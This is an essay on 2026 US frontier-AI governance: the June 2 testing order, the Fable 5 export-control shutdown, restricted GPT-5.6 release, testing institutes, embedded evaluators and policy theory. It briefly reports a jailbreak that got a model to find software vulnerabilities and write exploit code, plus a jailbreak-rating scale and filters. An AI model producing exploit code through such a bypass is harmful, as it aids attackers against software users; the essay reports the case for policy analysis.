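### The June 2 order

Officials had worried about AI-assisted hacking since April, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model. President Trump was due to sign an order on testing such models at a May ceremony with technology executives, but the White House canceled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Lawfare. The version Trump signed on June 2 gave the government up to 30 days of early access to a model instead of 90. The calls may have led to that change, but officials had also argued among themselves for weeks about how strict the program should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model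 release* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can then let the government examine a covered model before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Agencies had 60 days to design the details with AI developers. The order calls this process voluntary and says that it authorizes no licensing requirement.

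Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, although many press reports said they came before its public release. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or say how long a model may stay with them, so the public could wait indefinitely. Developers are the only group it names as helping agencies design the framework. An ordinary agency rule would have gone through public comment.

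### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

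The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive goods and software to foreigners. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes an unpublished letter that required a license before any foreign person could use the models, reportedly under rules on military-intelligence uses. The government never announced the letter in the *Federal Register*. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, such controls usually target a particular use, such as developing a weapon, so they were a poor fit for suspending a whole service.

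The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. These were a company's tests of its own product, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

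The government has published no evidence of its own. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources who said officials feared that a China-linked group could use the jailbreak to reach Mythos's abilities. If so, Anthropic's tests only partly address that fear, because officials would have been worried about what else the jailbreak might unlock. A senior White House official told Politico that the government turned to export controls only after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and called the order a misunderstanding.

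On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

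After the dispute, the government had more access to Anthropic's knowledge than the June 2 order could require. Anthropic promised early access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. Officials gained information they badly needed, but some of their testing now depends on resources from a company they are testing.

### Twenty companies and GPT-5.6

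In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, its next model, to a few partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model on June 26 to about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

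OpenAI complied two weeks after the government used export controls against Anthropic. But a person familiar with the matter told Axios that OpenAI had already been working with officials on the release before then, so the controls can't fully explain its cooperation. They may help explain the terms, since OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release but hadn't expected such a tight limit. Axios's source gave another reason for the limit, GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" abilities.

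### Licensing without a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The government sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and tells the company when it can release it to the public, although Congress has passed no law giving it that role. *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the June 2 order an involuntary licensing system in practice and says the restrictions on both companies proved it.

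The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instead presents the order as a way to advance innovation and strengthen the country's cyber defenses. Axios's source also denied that the administration was suddenly becoming more heavy-handed and said that this was how it handled models of that caliber. The order did not create a licensing power, and the Commerce Department used an older one. So the licensing argument depends on what would happen to a company that refused a request. Anthropic's case suggests an answer, but one case with disputed circumstances can't establish a rule.

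An ordinary licensing law would also give companies things they now lack, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. Just Security argues that the largest developers may be content without them, because informal decisions favor companies with access to the White House. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman, which advised companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. But Anthropic and OpenAI were both pressing the administration to write the process down, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). That is evidence against the idea that they welcomed informal decisions, at least while those decisions were losing them customers.

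Most of these critics accept that the government may need to review dangerous models but object to how it did so. Bailey (2026) argues in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that without agreed measures of risk, officials can't tell a new danger from an old vulnerability in a more powerful model.

### What the government has not disclosed

Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 the government withheld all 30 further records it had found (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

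| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information law, privileged advice |
| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority, May 24 | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same information law, confidential business information |

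The list describes the messages as identifying partners cleared for early access to a covered model, and the government says it drew the names from customer lists the companies had submitted. So it seems that companies proposed partners and the government cleared them, which is closer to Axios's account of GPT-5.6 than to OpenAI's. The messages continued for more than two months after GPT-5.6's broad launch.

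The public still doesn't know which law the framework rests on or which companies take part. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Secrecy about test methods is easier to defend than secrecy about the threshold, because published tests could help companies train models to pass them and help attackers find weaknesses. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while agencies kept their methods secret. This approach is harder to apply to AI because, unlike key length, a model's hacking ability has no agreed measure.

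Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. Bailey wants the government to attach a set response to each level. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on the first measure, and officials would have had less reason to act. The companies writing the scale could therefore affect when the government intervenes.

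### Testing institutes in Washington and London

The US government already had a civilian body for testing models, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also tasked it with protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its name now puts innovation first and omits safety, but the center continued to test models and their safeguards, including Fable's.

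CAISSI has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In 2025, Google spent $16.5 million on lobbying and Meta spent $26 million, though not all of it on AI. The center's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The center has also stopped publishing its research. It still publicly assessed Chinese models in May and July, according to National Law Review, but the public learned of its favorable view of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic's announcement.

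Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The center's original weakness remains, because the June order lets the NSA decide which models are covered and gives the center's parent agency a consulting role.

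Britain's AI Security Institute also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025. The government exempts it from normal civil service pay limits so that it can compete with AI companies for staff. It has less legal leverage over American developers than Washington does, but companies give it access, and it spent the weeks before Fable's launch testing the model's safeguards alongside the US government. Conner's question about foreign governments matters to Britain because a secret American rule could end that access without the British public knowing why.

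### Technical knowledge in Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of technical advice. Over 23 years, the office wrote about 750 reports for congressional committees, overseen by a politically balanced board of twelve legislators. Congress closed it in the 1990s as part of a push for smaller government led by Newt Gingrich. By then it cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

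Lobbyists, companies and outside groups now supply much of what the office used to provide. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that staffers come to him saying only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Fellowships also place technologists in congressional offices, but some critics say too many have links to the industry.

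Germany kept its parliamentary technology office, which published a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's release. Congress was slower, but lack of knowledge isn't its only problem. Senators who understood the Hugging Face incident still disagreed about what to do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them, as Amodei had proposed in his September essay. The terms appear in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

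| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff from METR | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Who publishes | METR, without an Anthropic veto | Each group independently |
| What the company can change | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

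Both arrangements are much better than showing an evaluator only what a company chooses to send. An evaluator with an employee's access can notice a problem that nobody thought to mention. Redactions are harder to judge, because a company has good reason to remove details that would help a hacker, but readers may then see an evaluator's conclusion without the evidence for it.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, who work for the government, whereas AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press noted. Even if a company can't veto METR's reports, METR may worry that a harsh one would lead the company to drop it. METR has some protection because it works at both companies, and one would look bad if it ended the arrangement while the other continued.

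The outside auditors promised in the White House Accord will add more private checks by the end of December. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role government testing plays if companies hire their own evaluators. Government testers could still bring classified knowledge of threats, and no company chooses or pays them.

### OpenAI dismisses three researchers

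On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported that month.

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

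Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality policy while raising a legitimate safety concern, and a company can enforce that policy more strictly against critics. Anyone judging between the accounts would need to see the policy, the messages to METR and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

Whoever is right, the dispute matters for the evaluators who arrived at OpenAI a month later, because they depend on employees to tell them where to look. Employees may keep quiet if they aren't sure what they can say. A published rule on what staff may tell evaluators would protect the company's secrets and the staff.

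### Promoting an industry and checking it

The Commerce Department now combines promotion and oversight, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did for nuclear power. It promotes American business, houses the testing center and runs the export controls that took Fable offline.

The events of June are evidence against the simplest version of this worry. An administration that wanted American companies to dominate AI still forced one of the leading developers to withdraw its best models, at a high cost to the company. But the dangers it acted on, hacking and foreign access, fit its own priorities. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. No model faced comparable action over those risks in June or July.

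Another danger is that the government could favor some companies over others. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and the two were still in litigation when the Commerce Department acted. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have restricted Mythos too, but argues that secrecy and past retaliation leave little reason to trust this one. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that Anthropic wasn't the only target, though OpenAI's restrictions were lighter and came before release.

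OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed different remedies. OpenAI's June blueprint called for a mandatory evaluation by the testing center before release, but the center could not block a model, and the company could release it if the center missed its deadline. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology notes that this requirement would be only as strong as the center's staffing. The center has a budget of $10 million and might often miss the deadline. Anthropic proposed a system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

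The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act's July text would give suspensions like Fable's a clearer legal basis. But the Secretary of Commerce would hold them, so the same department would still both promote and oversee the industry.

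## Do these theories fit a fast-moving technology?

Baumgartner and Jones developed their theory on slow-moving industries such as nuclear power, where a small group kept control for about two decades. Frontier AI moves much faster. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable model three days after its release. If the theory fits AI anyway, the record should show four things:

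1. a stable period in which a few people controlled the issue;
2. a new issue definition and new venues before that control broke;
3. many small policy changes and a few very large ones;
4. a new institution that lasts after attention fades.

### Ten years of hearings and state bills

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has the longest yearly series on attention in Congress. It counts witnesses at AI hearings rather than hearings, and gives exact figures for only some years. A summary page, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), describes the rest. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers earlier state laws, and the *2025 State of State AI Policy* by MultiState, a government relations firm, counts state bills.

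| Year | Witnesses at AI hearings (Stanford HAI) | State AI bills introduced (MultiState) | State AI laws enacted (Stanford HAI) | State AI laws enacted (MultiState) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | – | – | – |
| 2018–2019 | Gradual rise | – | – | – |
| 2020 | Low | – | Fewer than 10 | – |
| 2021 | Low | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 18 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 131 | – | 49 | – |
| 2024 | Fewer than 102 | 634 | 131 | 99 |
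| 2025 | 102 | 1,208 | 150 | 144 |
| 2026 | No full count | No full count | No full count | No full count |

The number of witnesses rose 628 percent from 2022 to 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, and in 2025 it was still only 22 percent below that peak. The number of state laws grew 167 percent from 2023 to 2024 and 15 percent the next year, though these figures come from two editions whose counting methods may differ. The number of state bills nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the share that became law fell from 16 to 12 percent.

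Congress was already paying more attention to AI before ChatGPT. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), 173 pieces of legislation in the 2019–2020 Congress dealt with or mentioned AI. Jacobson and colleagues report nearly 150 state AI bills in 2019–2022.

The figures for 2026 are incomplete. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports, from a count at New York University, that states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. Nearly every state with a session in 2026 introduced AI bills, according to the trade group CCIA (2026). For Congress, an online list called *Hearings* includes 23 meetings held from January to April 2026, but only 12 have AI in their titles. Half of those 12 belong to one House committee's series on workers, schools and training. One of the other meetings, on the stone slab industry,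 is listed because the subcommittee's name includes AI. The list is partial and ends in May, before the summer's events.

The datasets also disagree. Counts of state AI laws for 2025 range from 131, by CCIA's economist, to 159, by the New York University team. That gap of 28 is larger than the increase of 19 from 2024 to 2025 in Stanford HAI's figures. One reason the counts differ is that Stanford HAI includes only laws whose text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

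Even a complete ten-year series would be too short to show heavy tails. It would contain nine year-on-year changes, and the kurtosis of n numbers can't exceed n − 2 + 1/(n − 1), which is 7.125 for nine. A single large outlier, whatever its cause, can bring the kurtosis close to that limit, so a high value would mean little. A series would need at least 75 changes to reach the average of 72.42 that Jones and colleagues found for budgets.

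Nine changes are also too few to show how often large jumps happen. If every year has the same independent chance of a jump like the one in 2023, one jump in nine years is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with anything from about one every 350 years to about one every two. Researchers could get more data by pooling the 50 states, but states copy each other's laws, so they aren't independent cases. Brennen found that most of the 14 laws on companion chatbots passed in the first half of 2026 built on two laws from 2025.

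### Checking the four predictions

The record does not show a quiet period under company control. In a monopoly, insiders should supply most of the witnesses while few people are watching. But companies' share of witnesses grew along with attention, from 13 percent in 2017–2018 to 27 percent in 2023–2024 and 37 percent in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, although a mixed category that includes civil society reached 38 percent. The early percentages rest on very few people, and testimony measures access, so companies could have had influence elsewhere.

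New definitions and venues appeared before the alarm of September 2026 and the November election. In 2025, two Democratic-controlled states passed laws on companion chatbots. In the first half of 2026, six Democratic-controlled states and eight Republican-controlled states passed such laws or similar ones. The federal government may have encouraged this, because Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempted child safety and data centers. Brennen thinks both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. According to the R Street Institute, the dominant concern in Congress by mid-2025 was the race with China, and that definition favored lighter rules. So the order of events fits the theory for chatbots and data centers, but no federal law on frontier models has followed.

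Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts many small policy changes and a few very large ones. The small changes are easy to find in US AI policy. *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports that 67 of that year's 144 new state laws restricted deepfakes, and that most of the 28 with requirements for private companies were narrow. Federal agencies issued 25 AI-related regulations in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. As of June 2025, Congress had enacted only targeted AI provisions and no broad law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. But any theory of gradual policymaking would also predict many small changes, so the evidence for punctuated equilibrium has to come from the very large ones, which can't be identified by counting laws. The EU's AI Act is the best candidate. The US candidates are weaker, since President Biden's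 executive order on AI lasted 15 months and Colorado's broad 2024 law never took effect in its original form.

The federal testing center is the main test case for whether a new institution lasts. In December 2024 Leicht argued that government safety institutes were the best result of the first wave of attention, partly because companies resist a new institution less than a new regulation. He also warned that the American one was at risk because it came out of Biden's contested order. It survived the order's repeal, but with a new name, a changed mission and a small budget.

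It is too early to say whether the center will outlast public attention, because attention has not faded. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the House Financial Services Committee held more hearings across three Congresses, from 2007 to 2013, according to *C-QUERI* (2025), which describes a dataset of hearings. If AI follows the same course, the attention that surged in 2023 could last until about 2029.

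### Did AI companies ever have a monopoly?

The argument that companies led a monopoly over AI policy, which later broke, starts in 2023. Companies supplied the voluntary pledges that Biden's staff built on, their executives advised Congress, and many officials treated AI as a technical matter best left to its makers. Then residents, parents and state officials redefined the issue. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, states passed frontier AI laws, and voters elected candidates who had campaigned against technology companies. This account explains why a president who called fears about AI a hoax soon afterwards asked six companies to sign a safety document.

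The supposed monopoly was weak from the start. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 over OpenAI's opposition, and only the governor's veto stopped it. The EU enacted its AI Act the same year. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about what the rules should be.

Data centers fit the idea of a broken monopoly much better than frontier models do. For 15 years, Brennen writes, state laws on data centers did little except grant tax breaks. In 2026 Washington and Maine reduced those breaks, Oklahoma required utilities to charge their largest customers for the costs of serving them, and Idaho limited where data centers could buy cooling water. States had enacted 28 data center laws by July 1, only one more than by the same date in 2025, so a researcher who counted laws would have missed the change.

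The second possibility is that AI never had a monopoly because its subsystem was still forming. Jacobson and colleagues argue that early AI policy had no settled coalitions, problem definitions or institutional home. They cite research describing coalitions in such new fields as "in an embryonic stage". Even a single Senate subcommittee defined the problem in different ways. Its six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, which *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes, covered rules for AI companies, journalism and election deepfakes.

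In 2023 safety advocates were working with what Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, calls a "blank piece of paper". They could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies. By 2025 legislators had formed opinions, and many saw AI safety as Biden-era regulation.

Congress still has no committee with clear responsibility for AI. Lau and colleagues reported that Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost the Senate Democratic leadership vote on December 1, 2026 to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position on one.

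The idea that a policy subsystem is still forming explains why OpenAI, Anthropic and Governor Newsom all changed their positions within about two years. But almost any disorder fits that idea, so testing it requires signs that a subsystem has finished forming, such as one lead committee, a regular set of witnesses and positions that stop reversing. It also leaves out the advantage developers have in the meantime, when they make the decisions while officials argue over who should act.

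The third possibility is that companies kept control and public attention produced only voluntary promises. The evidence is strong at the federal level. Alarm in 2023 led to pledges and an order that the next president repealed, and the Accord that followed renewed alarm in 2026 leaves companies to write its standards. Several states also retreated. Texas removed most duties on private companies from its broad AI bill before passing it, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of general protections against algorithmic discrimination. Twenty-nine states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by July, down from 39 at the same point in 2025.

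The states also provide the best evidence against it. In September 2026, while executives endorsed self-regulation in Washington, Newsom signed binding laws, described in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). The state's main business lobby opposed one of them, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. Another requires independent child safety audits of chatbot operators. Broadband Breakfast reported that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after CCIA asked for a veto.

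In October eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Illinois legislators passed a requirement for yearly outside audits of frontier models, a provision dropped from California's SB 53 a year earlier. If companies controlled the government, it probably would not have forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models.

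The forming subsystem is the most convincing account of AI policy as a whole, because no group of insiders dominated the quiet years before 2023. The evidence on federal rules for frontier models since then points to continued company control, with the export-control order as the main exception.

### What rival theories explain better

Punctuated equilibrium explains little about why some allies stay together for years. The political scientist Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework explains this better. It groups officials, researchers, journalists and lobbyists by their basic beliefs, which change more slowly than their views on particular policies. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US* uses the framework to identify two coalitions under Biden, "innovation regulationists", who wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls. It uses their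 rivalry to explain why binding rules remained limited.

The framework fits the fight over SB 1047. Leicht reports that the bill's critics largely kept opposing it after substantial concessions, which suggests that they objected to this kind of regulation and not just to the bill's wording. Two of the groups that sponsored SB 1047 later sponsored SB 53 as well.

But two coalitions are too few. People worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction both want strict rules, yet Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* treats "safetyists" as a separate camp that wants licenses for frontier models, audits before release and an international regime. OpenAI also asked for licenses in 2023 but soon moved away from that position, so support for the same policy doesn't reliably indicate shared beliefs. Sabatier expected coalitions to last a decade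 or more, and frontier AI policy is too young to test that.

Kingdon's multiple streams theory better explains why a proposal succeeds at one moment and fails at another. In 2023 and 2026, the White House acted quickly because companies had already offered promises it could use. Policy windows can also close within months. *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), from the industry group Chamber of Progress, reports that in 28 hearings that year, legislators moved from discussing a new federal agency to discussing specific harms in each sector. The group had reason to welcome that shift, but no new agency followed. Like punctuated equilibrium, Kingdon's theory identifies most windows only after they open.

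Capture theory is most useful for explaining who benefits from the result. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Stigler's argument that companies with a lot at stake work harder to influence rules than voters, who each have little at stake. This fits the narrowing of the Texas bill. It also helps explain why residents did well against data centers, since people who live near one have a lot at stake too. It is a poor fit for June 2026, when Anthropic lost sales and its rival OpenAI soon faced restrictions as well. A weak rule alone also doesn't meet Wei and colleagues' test for capture.

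### What speed changes

Rapid technological change could shorten the stable period. Less than three years passed between ChatGPT's release and California's first frontier AI law, far less time than the nuclear monopoly lasted. But such a short period might only mean that AI policy was never stable.

A fast-moving technology gives officials more problems to respond to, so a backlog builds up sooner, but legislatures still work at their usual pace. Most state legislatures finish their sessions by July, so most legislators could not act on the alarm of September 2026 until 2027. Bodies that can act within days or weeks therefore gain influence, as the Commerce Department did in June and the White House did in September.

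Legislators also face the Collingridge dilemma. As Carvão and colleagues explain, a technology is easy to control while its effects are unclear, but hard to control once they are clear, because by then people depend on it. Leicht argues that safety campaigners faced an early version of this problem after ChatGPT. They asked for rules against harms that had mostly not yet happened, so companies would have borne the costs immediately, while the benefits would have come later. Some had also stressed biological weapons, and lost credibility when evidence suggested that the danger was still limited.

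Officials have changed several rules before they took effect, but usually for political reasons, as with Colorado's AI Act. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that California moved the start of its AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026. SB 53, by contrast, took effect three months after Newsom signed it. The best example of technology outdating a rule is the 2023 threshold of 10^26 operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below. Duties about conduct, such as protecting whistleblowers, should last longer because they don't depend on how developers train a model.

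Speed also makes recent information more valuable. Suppose outside experts need six months to understand a new model well enough to advise legislators. If a developer releases a major model every two years, legislators have current advice three-quarters of the time, but if it releases one every six months, the advice is always about the previous model. Only people with continuing access can keep up, and most of them work for developers.

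This advantage is not permanent, and companies don't always control it. People took Coxon's warning seriously because he had just left Anthropic, and OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face gave its critics their best evidence. Residents know more about their electricity bills than developers do. Anthropic has promised the government early access to its models, which could narrow the gap further if it keeps that promise.

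### Telecommunications after 1996

Congress wrote the Telecommunications Act of 1996 during an earlier technological change. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) recounts that the law updated a 1934 act that had regulated telephone, broadcasting and cable separately. Digital technology made those divisions obsolete, because any network could carry calls or video. Congress tried to create competition rather than predict which technology would win, and it let companies enter each other's markets in return for opening their own.

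The history fits part of the theory. The 1934 framework lasted 62 years before one large change in 1996. Many smaller changes followed as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. But the results were not what Congress intended. Large companies bought smaller ones, much of the old AT&T recombined after an antitrust suit had broken it up, and a couple of national companies took over most local cable. The 1996 act also did not address the emerging internet, where some of the most powerful companies then grew, so more and more of the industry developed outside a law that was still in force.

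Institutions can last without achieving their original purpose. The FCC survived, but according to Brookings its role changed from policing monopolies to refereeing disputes between competitors. So survival alone would be a poor measure of the AI testing center's success.

Brookings concludes that AI rules should focus on how powerful companies behave, starting with fair access to chips, computing power and models. It expects models to become cheap and interchangeable, and companies to earn their profits from applications instead, much as telephone companies moved into bundled services. Events since February have weakened that forecast for the strongest models. The government restricted Fable and GPT-5.6 because it thought their hacking abilities were exceptional.

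The two cases also differ in what government could offer. In 1996 telephone and cable companies wanted to enter markets that the law had closed to them, so Congress could open those markets in exchange for new duties. AI companies can already sell almost anywhere in the United States, so the main thing Congress can offer them is protection from state laws. In 1996 Congress could also rely on an agency with six decades of experience and the power to make binding rules, while the AI testing center was three years old in 2026 and had no comparable power.
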